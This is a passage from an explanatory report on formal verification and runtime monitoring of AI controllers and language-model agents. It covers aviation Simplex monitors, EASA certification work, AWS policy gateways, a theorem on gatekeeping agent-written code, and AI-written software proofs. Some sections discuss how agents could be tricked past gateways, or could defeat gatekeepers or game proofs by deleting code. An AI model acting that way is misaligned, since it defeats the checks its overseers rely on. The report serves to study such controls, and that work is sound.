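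In the satellite test, the longer horizon gave more warning, but with the largest network it raised alarms in more than half of the approaches. An alarm meant that the certificate failed somewhere the satellite could reach, though it might never have gone there. If each alarm had triggered a backup, most of these approaches would have ended early, many perhaps unnecessarily.

Frequent switching is another problem. Suppose the drone in the first example is at 64 metres, descending at 10 m/s. The monitor switches to the backup, and one second later the drone is at 55.5 metres and descending at 7 m/s, which is safe according to the table. If the monitor returns control and the controller dives again, the backup has to take over after another second. The monitor could wait until the drone has stopped descending before returning control, but the drone would then spend more of its flight under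 the backup, which can do little except keep it safe.

All of this assumes that a safe backup exists. TaxiNet's guard could abort because an aircraft can stop on a taxiway, but one in the air has to keep flying or come down. In a German Aerospace Center study of cargo aircraft, which Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the fallback is to end the flight before the aircraft reaches a populated area. That protects people on the ground only if the aircraft flies over uninhabited land, and it would not protect passengers if there were any on board.

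### Flight tests in 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent flights of AI controllers still rely on a person as backup. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 in tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot in the cockpit watches the agent and can retake control with a switch. A pilot can deal with situations that no specification covers, but nobody can prove that a pilot will react in time.

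The X-62A VISTA, another modified F-16, flew two test programmes in April 2026. In one, AI agents used an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The other included software meant to keep autonomous agents within limits the operator set (Bennet, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*). This second programme is the closest of these tests to the Simplex arrangement, but Bennet's account does not mention a formal proof or how often the software intervened.

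## Aviation certification and an estimator of component life

An experimental aircraft can fly under an unproved AI controller because a pilot is ready to take over. Before putting a neural network into ordinary service, a manufacturer must give a regulator evidence that the network is safe enough for its job. In a project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace examined what formal proofs could add to that evidence, and they published their report in April 2023.

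The test case was a neural network that estimates a mechanical bearing's remaining useful life, meaning how much longer it can run before it wears out. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the network as an industrial use case for maintenance on the ground. The summary does not report any airline relying on the network, so it is best treated as an industrial demonstration.

### Why a maintenance aid came first

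A wrong estimate of a bearing's life usually does less harm than a wrong turn in flight. If the estimate is too low, the airline throws away a good bearing, and if it is too high, the airline replaces a worn one late. Existing practice also limits the harm, because operators get maintenance credit for health monitoring only on tasks that do not affect safety, according to the paper *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026).

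The task also requires the estimated remaining life to fall as wear rises, which engineers can specify without defining any images or traffic situations.

In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from Collins, Cofer (2023) proposed two places to start certifying neural networks. The first is in functions whose failure would have only minor consequences. For these, the developer could test the network as a black box and might also have to describe its data, basic design and operating conditions. The second is with networks that take a few well-defined sensor inputs. These could serve even the most critical functions, but the developer would have to justify the claim that they have no unintended behaviour. Cofer did not yet expect complex networks to meet that requirement.

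Proofs are most useful in the second group, but a ground-based maintenance aid fits more naturally in the first. ForMuLA is therefore stronger evidence that a certification file can include proofs than that a regulator would need a proof for this network.

### Turning expectations into formulas

The estimator takes a time window of condition indicators, which are quantities that are computed from sensor readings and track the state of the bearing. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini et al., 2023) formalises requirements on the estimator, such as stability and monotonicity. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of problems from Collins in the yearly verification competition. The set has three such networks and adds a third kind of requirement, an if-then rule.

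In simplified form, with x₀ for a recorded input and f for the estimate, the requirements look like this:

| Requirement | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | If x is within δ of x₀, then f(x) is within ε of f(x₀) | Sensor noise changes the estimate only slightly |
| Monotonicity | If x shows more wear than x₀, then f(x) ≤ f(x₀) | More wear never lengthens the estimated life |
| If-then rule | If x lies in a stated range, then f(x) lies in a stated range | A badly worn bearing gets a short estimate |

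Suppose the network estimates 400 hours for a recorded input, the sensors are accurate to within 1 percent, and the engineers accept a change of up to 20 hours in the estimate. The verifier then searches all inputs within 1 percent of the recorded one for any that produces an estimate below 380 or above 420 hours. A result of "unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists, which proves that the network is stable at that point.

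"More wear" must be defined carefully because the network receives each indicator as a series of values. Kirov and colleagues note that one of their uses of "monotonicity" refers to an indicator's values within the time window, not to the relation between the indicator and the estimate.

The engineers want each requirement to hold for every input the network could receive. Current tools could not prove that efficiently, so Kirov and colleagues replaced each global requirement with many local ones, each centred on a point in the test data. The share of possible inputs left uncovered depends on the number of input variables. Suppose a network had one input variable, ranging from 0 to 100, with test points at 0, 10, 20 and so on, and each proof covered 2 units on either side. The proofs would cover 40 percent of the range. With 20 such variables and a test point at every combination, they would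 cover 0.4²⁰ of the possible inputs, or about one in 91 million.

That comparison is harsh, because real readings cluster together and many may lie close to a test point. A verifier cannot determine whether they do, because that depends on the data. Kirov and colleagues left a mathematical limit on the error of this approximation to future work.

### What the demonstration achieved

Kirov and colleagues combined abstract interpretation, a family of techniques that includes bound propagation, with simulations that search for counterexamples. Using both resolves more cases than either would alone, though some can remain unresolved.

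They report that their numerical results confirm the approach is applicable. EASA's summary is similarly general. EASA concludes that the demonstrations provide concrete evidence that formal methods, supported by statistics, can help check data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The summary includes no proof count or solving times, and EASA calls for further work before the tools can handle networks with many inputs. The project therefore supports the claim that engineers can write these requirements formally and run a verifier on them, but it is weak evidence about how often an industrial network would pass.

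EASA carried the results into a larger research project, MLEAP, with Airbus Protect and two other partners. EASA lists the project's three test cases as drone collision avoidance, visual inspection for maintenance, and transcription of air traffic control radio. Transcription is much harder to specify than the life of a bearing because the correct output depends on what a person said.

Engineers could also choose a model that is easier to verify. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* describes an engine-life estimator with 333 rules and 13 numerical inputs. Its output is a piecewise polynomial, so a solver could analyse the model without approximation. However, nobody ran a solver on this one, and the paper does not claim that it is certifiable.

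### Where a proof goes in the file

For conventional aircraft software, engineers show that their tests exercise the structure of the code, and they trace each part of the code to a requirement. Cofer argues that neither kind of evidence works for a neural network, because exercising every part of the network is too easy to be informative and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Engineers therefore lack evidence that training has not introduced unintended behaviour.

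Cofer's outline of the draft industry standard, as it stood in 2023, divides the work into four stages. The last column shows where a proof about the network would help:

| Stage | What the developer has to show | Role of a proof about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The data are complete and represent the operating conditions | Small: this needs statistics and expert review |
| Checking the trained model | It behaves well between training points, under small disturbances and near the edge of its operating conditions | Main use: a guarantee for every input in a stated region |
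| Writing the program | The code implements the model | Small: conventional software verification applies |
| Installing it on the target hardware | The trained model's properties still hold | Partial: rounding and timing need separate evidence |

In the second stage, a proof could replace very dense testing. Cofer lists formal methods, traditional mathematical reasoning and extremely dense data as alternative ways to justify the absence of unintended behaviour. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) write that aviation guidance advocates formal methods both in managing the learning process and in verifying the final model.

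A proof of stability cannot replace accuracy tests. A network that output "500 hours" for every input would be stable, and its estimate would never rise with wear. Only data from real bearings can show whether the estimates are accurate.

A verifier can also produce evidence against certification. Cofer describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network, carried out with the verifier Marabou. The aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but not always from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A developer would have to correct or justify that behaviour before presenting the favourable result to a regulator.

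### The operating conditions are the weak point

All of this evidence depends on a description of the operating conditions. Developers commonly let each input vary freely between its lowest and highest values in the training data. According to Liu's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, this treats the inputs as independent, although aircraft sensor readings are often strongly correlated. The verifier may then return counterexamples that could never occur and are useless for certification.

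A made-up estimator shows the problem. Let v be the vibration of a bearing and T its temperature, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the estimated life in hours be

1,000 − 500v − 500T.

The estimate must be at most 300 hours whenever v is at least 0.8. If v and T can vary independently, the verifier finds the counterexample v = 0.8 and T = 0, for which the estimate is 600 hours. But suppose that bearings that vibrate more also run hotter, and that v and T never differ by more than 0.2 in the data. Then T is at least 0.6 whenever v is at least 0.8, so the estimate is at most 300 hours, as required.

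Liu proposes describing the operating conditions by the convex hull of the data, the smallest region that contains every data point and the line segment between any two points in the region. Leading verifiers can already handle such regions. In the example, the hull takes up 36 percent of the square of possible values. With ten independent pairs of inputs like this one, the hull would take up about 0.004 percent of the box of possible values.

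The smaller region removes false alarms, but it can also exclude inputs that cause real failures. If the temperature sensor sticks at zero, the estimator receives the input that the hull excluded and reports 600 hours for a badly worn bearing. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover that input. The hull can also be too large. If temperature stays low for most of a bearing's life and rises sharply at the end, the hull includes straight lines between early and late readings that pass through combinations no bearing produces.

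Engineers therefore have to decide which sensor faults and rare conditions belong in the description, and they need a runtime monitor to detect inputs outside it. Cofer's list of tools includes such monitors. If the description omits a condition that occurs in service, the tests and proofs that rely on the description may not reveal the omission.

### Guidance and rules in preparation

EASA has developed its guidance in a series of concept papers. The first, in 2021, covered AI that assists people. The second, in 2024, added systems that work with people and can make decisions under human oversight. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) summarises the current objectives: developers have to quantify how well the network generalises to new data, verify the network against a formal specification, and show that it is stable and robust across all its operating conditions. A third concept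 paper, released for comment in June 2026, extends the guidance to advanced automation and reinforcement learning.

Binding rules are further behind. EASA published its first proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, and was planned for 2026 according to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

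Manufacturers are also waiting for joint guidance from two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their committee, formed in 2019, held an open consultation on the draft in August and September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), presented that August at a meeting of the FAA, the US regulator, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the guidance as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including example uses and a study of reinforcement learning, is due in June 2027.

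The FAA is taking part in much of this work. It was in the group that helped develop EASA's proposal, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. In June 2026 the two agencies agreed that their leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight-deck automation (Ryan 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). In its own 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA favours an incremental approach that builds experience on lower-risk uses first. Neither the roadmap nor the agreement requires formal proof for approval.

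Outside aviation, the most specific document is ISO/IEC 24029, an international standard on the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, published in 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods. Fink and colleagues group the standard with ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469, and say all three recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. They also describe a shared workflow in which a safety engineer identifies the hazard, a control engineer turns it into a concrete limit, and a formal-methods specialist writes that limit in a form a verifier can read. The team usually has to repeat these steps to get the specification right.

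### What the EU AI Act asks

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to maintain it throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which can be achieved through backup and fail-safe plans. The article sets no numerical threshold and does not mention formal proof.

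An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. For aircraft, the requirements take effect mainly through aviation rules. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to those requirements. A maintenance aid that affects only non-safety tasks would probably not count as high-risk.

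### Accepted as evidence

None of these documents requires formal proof, though the aviation drafts could still change. EASA's concept papers set objectives but do not prescribe tools for meeting them. EASA says that ForMuLA identified some formal methods as efficient "means of compliance" for certain objectives. In European aviation law, an acceptable means of compliance is one recognised way to meet a rule, and an applicant can propose another. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and ARP6983 is a recommended practice.

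*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes the objective that comes closest to requiring a proof, which is verification against a formal specification. Even under that objective, a developer could write the requirement in mathematics and then test it. EASA lists robustness testing and performance monitoring among the evidence it expects, in a 2026 paper for the UN's aviation organisation, ICAO. Manufacturers will therefore probably choose a proof where it costs less than the dense testing it would replace. For now, that is more likely for networks with few inputs.

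## Logical rule checks around language models

A language model accepts a vast range of inputs, and nobody can formally specify its correct replies. Companies that want formal guarantees therefore leave the model unverified and use a small program to check each answer or action against precise rules before it reaches the customer or the software the model operates. This resembles the Simplex architecture on aircraft, except that the backup is usually a refusal or a human employee.

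Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells two such checks, and both are in use. Automated Reasoning checks examine a chatbot's answers and became generally available in August 2025, according to *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). The other controls AI agents, which are language models that can act by calling tools, such as a program that issues refunds. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its general release in March 2026.

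### From a policy document to a verdict

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how the check on answers works:

1. The service splits a policy document into passages. A language model turns each passage into variables and logical rules, which the company's staff can review and correct.
2. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises, which are the facts of the case, and a conclusion.
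3. If the three translations disagree, the service reports the exchange as ambiguous.
4. If they agree, a solver compares the conclusion with the rules and premises. The answer is "valid" if they force the conclusion, "invalid" if they rule it out, and "satisfiable" if they allow it without forcing it.

Suppose a company's handbook contains the rule "full-time staff with at least 12 months' service may take leave", and a chatbot tells a part-time employee with two years' service that she may take leave. A literal translation of the rule is

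if fullTime and months ≥ 12, then mayTakeLeave.

The premises are that fullTime is false and months = 24, and the conclusion is mayTakeLeave. The solver answers two questions:

- Can the rule and the premises hold while mayTakeLeave is false? They can, because the rule applies only to full-time staff. The conclusion therefore does not follow.
- Can they hold while mayTakeLeave is true? They can, because nothing in the rule forbids leave for part-time staff. The rule therefore does not contradict the conclusion.

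The verdict is "satisfiable", and the service does not approve the answer. Most readers of the handbook would go further and call the answer wrong, because they would take the rule to mean that only full-time staff qualify. The verdict depends on how the language model translates the rule:

| Translation of the rule | Verdict on the answer |
|---|---|
| If full-time with at least 12 months' service, then leave | Satisfiable |
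| Leave if and only if full-time with at least 12 months' service | Invalid |
| If at least 12 months' service, then leave | Valid |

The third translation omits "full-time". The solver reasons correctly from that translation, and the service approves an answer that the handbook does not support.

The example that An and colleagues give of an "invalid" answer has the same ambiguity. The answer grants parental leave after three months, under a rule that employees with at least a year's service get it. The answer is invalid only if nobody else gets leave, which the rule does not state.

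The solver is most useful when several rules interact. In one example, based on a made-up pricing policy for a park, a senior citizen with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot wrongly answers no. Admission with the senior discount costs $35.75 including tax, but visitors can also buy credits for 60 cents that each count as a dollar towards the fee. Using credits reduces the discount, yet 15 of them bring the total down to $35.34. The solver found this case, while two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, judged the chatbot's answer to be correct. Newer models might not.

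### What "99 percent" measures

An and colleagues tested the service on an existing set of questions about policy documents. They added wrong answers by removing conditions, reversing claims or merging contradictory statements. The resulting set had 377 answers that the service should approve and 186 that it should not. They ran each of the 563 answers through the service three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using translated rules that no person had reviewed.

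They also gave "soundness" a new meaning, which is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals.

| Method | Soundness | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 99.4% | 14.9% | 10 of 179 |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 27 of 344 |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 98.2% | 32.4% | 30 of 396 |
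| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 93.0% | 86.3% | 118 of 1,094 |

By this measure, a checker that rejected everything would score 100 percent, and one that approved everything would score 67 percent. The service scored 99.4 percent largely because it approved only about one answer in nine. About one in 18 of the approved answers was wrong.

An and colleagues chose the measure because their customers want to know how often a request ends in a wrong approval. They count a rejected answer as a delay, not a failure, because it can go back to the chatbot for revision or on to an employee. This is reasonable for the company that runs the chatbot, but the share of approvals that are wrong, one in 18, matters more to someone who has just received an approved answer. The service is only slightly better here than the three language-model judges, which were wrong in about one approval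 in 13, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" for the service, most recently in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). Accuracy normally means the share of all verdicts that are correct, which was 42.4 percent in An and colleagues' test.

Human review of the rules improves the results. Without review, the service approved 11 of 44 correct answers about Ryanair's refund policy and 2 of 18 incorrect ones. After several hours of human work on the rules, it approved 20 of the correct answers and none of the incorrect ones. With only 18 incorrect answers in the test, the true share of incorrect answers approved could still be as high as about 15 percent. The reviewers had also run some of the tests while correcting the rules.

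Some of the corrections came from contradictions the solver exposed. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later makes an exception for passengers who were denied boarding. The translation turned both statements into absolute rules. When a test question described a passenger who had been denied boarding, the solver reported that the facts were impossible, and the reviewers could see which two rules conflicted.

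The solver's explanations can also help the chatbot revise its answers. Across policies from six businesses, the share of valid answers rose from 9 to 46 percent after three rounds of revision. The service itself judged which answers were valid, so these figures do not measure how many were correct.

### Why the translation carries no proof

The solver proves that a conclusion follows from formal rules and premises. Nobody can prove that those rules match the policy document, because the document has no formal meaning to compare them with. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a research system that enforces logical rules on agents. The paper lists three mistakes a language model can make when translating a policy into formal rules: leaving out a clause, adding a rule that the text does not support, or misstating a condition. The system checks that each written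 requirement has at least one formal rule representing it, which would catch a missing rule but not necessarily a missing condition within a rule.

Agreement among several translators is useful evidence, but their errors are not independent. With one translation, Amazon's service wrongly approved 4.8 percent of the answers it should have rejected. If three translations failed independently at that rate, all three would fail on about one in 9,000 such answers. A test with 558 of them would then probably contain no wrong approvals, but it contained 10. The models may misread the same phrases, and an error in the translated policy affects all three because they all depend on it.

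In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to translate English statements into logic and used a solver to check whether each translation was equivalent to a reference. The best version was right on the first attempt 44 percent of the time, and at least one of ten attempts was right 55 percent of the time. Larger models may do better, and the test is strict, since a single wrong condition counts as a failure. The extra attempts helped only modestly, which suggests that many errors were systematic.

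Even with a perfect translation into logic, a solver can approve a misleading statement. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) argues that people draw conclusions from true statements that do not logically follow from them. Suppose the chatbot tells a full-time employee, "You may take leave once you have worked here for two years." This follows from the 12-month rule, so a solver would approve it, but an employee with 18 months' service would wrongly conclude that she has to wait.

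### Permitting and refusing an agent's actions

An agent's actions are easier to check than a chatbot's answers. A tool call is already a structured request with a name, fields and values, so no language model has to translate it. AWS writes the rules for these requests in Cedar, its open-source access-control language. Each rule permits or forbids an action, depending on who requests it, what it affects and any further conditions.

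AWS explains on its security blog that a gateway stands between the agent and its tools and blocks every call that no rule permits. An example in Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* permits refunds below 200 for users with the role "refund-agent". Suppose the company adds a rule that forbids a second refund on the same order. For a user with the right role, the gateway then decides as follows:

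| Request | Does the permit rule apply? | Does the forbid rule apply? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund 150, first refund on the order | Yes | No | Allow |
| Refund 250, first refund on the order | No | No | Deny |
| Refund 150, second refund on the order | Yes | Yes | Deny |

If someone tricks the agent into attempting a refund of 5,000, the gateway still refuses it. The agent's reasoning can affect the decision only through the values in the request.

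Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, wrote a model of the rule engine in Lean and proved seven properties of it:

- If any forbid rule applies, the engine denies the request.
- If no permit rule applies, the engine denies the request.
- If the engine allows a request, some permit rule applies.
- The order of the rules and any duplicates make no difference.
- When the engine selects only the relevant rules to save time, it reaches the same decision as with the full set.
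- A rule that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a name with a number.
- Every computation finishes.

These proofs cover the 1,673-line model, but customers run a separate Rust program of 15,693 lines. The developers considered the available tools for verifying Rust too limited, so they compare the two versions on millions of random inputs every day. The guarantee for the deployed engine is therefore weaker than for NASA's Copilot monitors, where a tool proves that each generated C program matches its specification. Attempting the proofs revealed four bugs in Cedar's validator, and random testing found another 21 in various parts of Cedar.

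The proofs also don't show that a company's rules are the right ones. Cedar enforces a limit of 2,000 even if someone typed it by mistake. The engine also ignores any rule that causes an error when it runs, such as one with a misspelled field name. This is harmless for a permit rule, but ignoring a forbid rule can let a request through. The validator catches such mistakes beforehand if the company has described its data correctly.

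A solver can help people understand the rules they have written. Cedar can translate two sets of rules into logic and search for a request that one set allows and the other denies. If there is no such request, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", and an engineer who has tidied up the rules knows that no permission has changed. But AWS lets customers write rules in ordinary English and converts them to Cedar, which brings back the translation problem. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), which describes a similar translator for another rule language, warns that repeated runs on the same text can produce different rules.

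### Rules about a sequence of actions

A rule that limits each refund to 200 doesn't stop an agent from issuing ten refunds of 150 to the same customer, unless the rule also checks a running total that the software supplies. Tool permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent allowed to read customer records and send email can leak the records.

Rules that depend on earlier steps, like the temporal-logic monitors on aircraft, can prevent this. Suppose the agent may send outside email only if it has not yet read a customer record. The gateway has to remember one fact, so the model has two states:

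| State | Reading a record | Sending outside email |
|---|---|---|
| No record read yet | Allowed, and the state changes | Allowed |
| At least one record read | Allowed | Blocked |

No action leads from the second state back to the first, so no sequence of calls can read a record and then send outside email, however long the agent runs. A model checker can verify this by examining both states.

AWS released a service of this kind, Greenlight, as a preview on 1 December 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). The analyst Frank Dickson explains in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) that Greenlight's rules can depend on what has already happened in a task. Before the rules take effect, a solver checks every possible order of the agent's tool calls for one that breaks a rule.

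The only result so far is an AWS executive's account, reported in *AWS executives* (Faye, 2026), of an airline that handles 100,000 rebookings a day, where an error rate of 1 percent could strand 1,000 travellers. According to the executive, Greenlight recommended a rule that no passenger be left stranded and proved that it holds. A gateway can block an agent's calls but can't force the agent to make one, so the formal rule is probably narrower, for instance that the agent never cancels a booking before confirming a new one. That rule would not help a passenger whose flight the airline has cancelled and whom the agent never rebooks.

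Dickson also points out several limitations. The analysis assumes the tools' reports are true, so if an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof doesn't cover the result. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't apply to another spelling. The solver reaches no conclusion on some questions.

### The finite-rulebook theorem

Some agents write and run programs of their own, and a gatekeeper might have to decide from the code whether a program is safe to run. In November 2026, Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proved a limit on such decisions. The theorem has three assumptions:

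1. The programs can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory.
2. The requirement concerns what a program visibly does, such as never performing a forbidden action.
3. Every approval rests on finite evidence that another program can check in finite time.

Under these assumptions, no rulebook can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no program can decide whether any given program M eventually stops. For any M, we can build a second program that runs M and performs the forbidden action if M stops. This second program is safe exactly when M runs forever. A rulebook that approved all safe programs and no unsafe ones would therefore contain evidence for every M that runs forever. We could then run M while searching for that evidence. Eventually, either M would stop or the search would find the evidence, so we could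 always decide whether M stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

Any reliable rulebook must fail to approve at least one safe program. An example is a program that searches the rulebook for evidence that the program itself is safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If the rulebook approved this program, the program would find that evidence and break the rule. A reliable rulebook therefore never approves it, so the program searches forever and never performs the forbidden action.

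Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the ingredients are classical. He adds that the problem is worse for some other requirements. A gatekeeper can confirm every violation of "never perform the forbidden action" by running the program until the action occurs, but finite evidence cannot confirm every violation of "eventually answer every request". A time limit makes every requirement decidable, but for some programs a checker that is always right takes about as long as running the program for the whole period.

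These worst cases are mostly programs that someone has designed to defeat the gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle tried all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language, and reliable methods could determine whether a program was safe in 98.2 percent of cases. Among 2.2 million longer random programs, running each for 128 steps exposed all the known unsafe ones. These findings are less reassuring if the programs are written by a capable AI agent that might try to defeat the gatekeeper.

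### When refusing safe actions is acceptable

The theorem does not rule out a gatekeeper that refuses some safe programs. Pérez-Acle divides the safe programs into those the gatekeeper must approve and those it may approve or refuse. The gatekeeper then needs only a checkable list that includes all of the first group and no unsafe programs. His example is the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which admits an extension program only if it can prove the program safe.

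For a refund agent, the company might require the gateway to approve only refunds below 200 to the original buyer within 30 days of purchase. The gateway can check these conditions in a fixed number of steps. It would refuse a justified refund of 250, which an employee would then handle in a few minutes. The theorem doesn't apply here, because the agent submits a short form instead of a program. If the company also let the agent run its own code, it could run that code in a closed environment that blocks forbidden actions as they occur, instead of judging the code in advance.

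This works because the task is narrow. The company knows which actions the agent needs, and refusing any others does little harm. Nobody can write such a list for a general assistant, because users may ask for almost anything, and a short list would block many useful requests. Even in a narrow task, refusal can be harmful. If the airline's gateway blocks every rebooking it can't prove correct, some passengers will lose the last seat on the next flight while they wait for an employee.

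## AI-written proofs for 123 software libraries

The gateways, rule engines and flight monitors described above are ordinary programs. Researchers have known for decades how to prove properties of such programs, but the work took so long that few companies paid for it.

In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the language model Claude, and the formal-methods company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is a collection of functions that other programs call, for example to compress a file. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that such proofs no longer need years of expert effort. The libraries are in everyday use, but the proofs are a research result and apply to versions compiled for a processor that few of the libraries' users have.

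### What verification used to cost

Verification effort is usually compared with that for seL4, a kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what every other program may do. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort at two person-years to build seL4 and twenty to verify it, or about 435 lines per person-year of verification. The proof is 200,000 lines long, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). It shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input, a property called functional correctness.

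DARPA tested what such effort achieves in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Engineers rebuilt part of the software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, on top of the verified seL4 kernel. DARPA then gave professional attackers six weeks and access to a less critical part of the onboard computer. They could not break out of it and take over the flight controls. Most of the helicopter's software had no proof, so the kernel protected the helicopter much as a verified monitor contains an unverified controller. The test was demanding, but the attackers' failure does not prove that the helicopter is secure.

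### From a random test to a theorem

Many open-source projects already use fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Each project supplies a harness, a short program that passes the random bytes to the library. Like other tests, fuzzing covers only a sample of the possible inputs.

Anthropic and Theorem used the existing harnesses as specifications. Lim and colleagues describe the process:

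1. Compile the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a simple instruction set. Include standard checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash.
2. Combine the program with a formal description of the processor and of how Linux runs a program. Software then generates the theorem that the program never crashes, and nobody writes any part of it by hand.
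3. Have Claude write a proof in Rocq, a language for computer-checked proofs. Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves a new theorem about the patched program.

The theorem covers every input smaller than 64 MB. For each one, the program ends normally, without an invalid memory access or a failed internal check, however the modelled operating system responds. The limit is a setting, but raising it means repeating the proof. Some harnesses also compress data, decompress it and compare the result with the original. For those, the proof shows that the two match.

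An agent that is allowed to edit the program could make the theorem true by removing any code that might crash. The process therefore penalises patches, gives Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for an audit.

Claude found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing seldom reaches. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). If Claude had to patch a library, the guarantee covers only the patched version.

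The compression library zlib shows how much the choice of theorem matters. Its crash theorem would still hold if a faulty decompressor returned an empty file every time, unless the harness compared the result with the original. OpenNET reports that Claude separately proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published description of the format, which rules out a decompressor that always returns an empty file.

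### 180 million lines that nobody has to read

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs total 180 million lines. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. People need to read almost none of this proof text. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because a small checker rejects every invalid proof, so a model's hallucinations do no harm.

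The comparison with seL4 makes the new method look better than it is, because the absence of crashes is a much weaker property than functional correctness. A fairer comparison is with a blockchain company's proof that any transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. The proof took people four weeks of work in July 2025. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* estimates that AI agents could now do more than 95 percent of it, though the company has not repeated the work to check. Proofs also still take computing time. The improvements that Lim and colleagues say the method needs include generating proofs with less computation and reusing them when libraries share code.

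### Processors that people use

The theorems cover programs that run on RISC-V, do one thing at a time and have all their library code built into the program file. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different standard library, glibc, that is loaded when the program starts.

That difference adds a lot of work. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) compares two versions of a function that checks whether two pieces of text are the same. The simple RISC-V version has 14 instructions and 4 jumps, while the version glibc selected on the test machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. After about six weeks, Leip's team published a proof about complete runs of an x86 program built with glibc. The proof assumes a particular processor model and no outside interference, and it allows the program to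 crash before its main part begins.

### A proof that misses the second read

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzzing harness makes a poor specification because it usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order. They illustrate this with a small made-up library that opens a file, reads it in pieces and closes it. Its read function should never return more bytes than remain unread, but it mistakenly compares each request with the file's total size.

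The harness opens the file, reads once and closes it. A single read starts at the beginning, where the total size and the remaining size are the same, so the proof succeeds. A program that reads a 64-byte file in two pieces of 40 bytes goes wrong:

| | First read | Second read |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0 | 40 |
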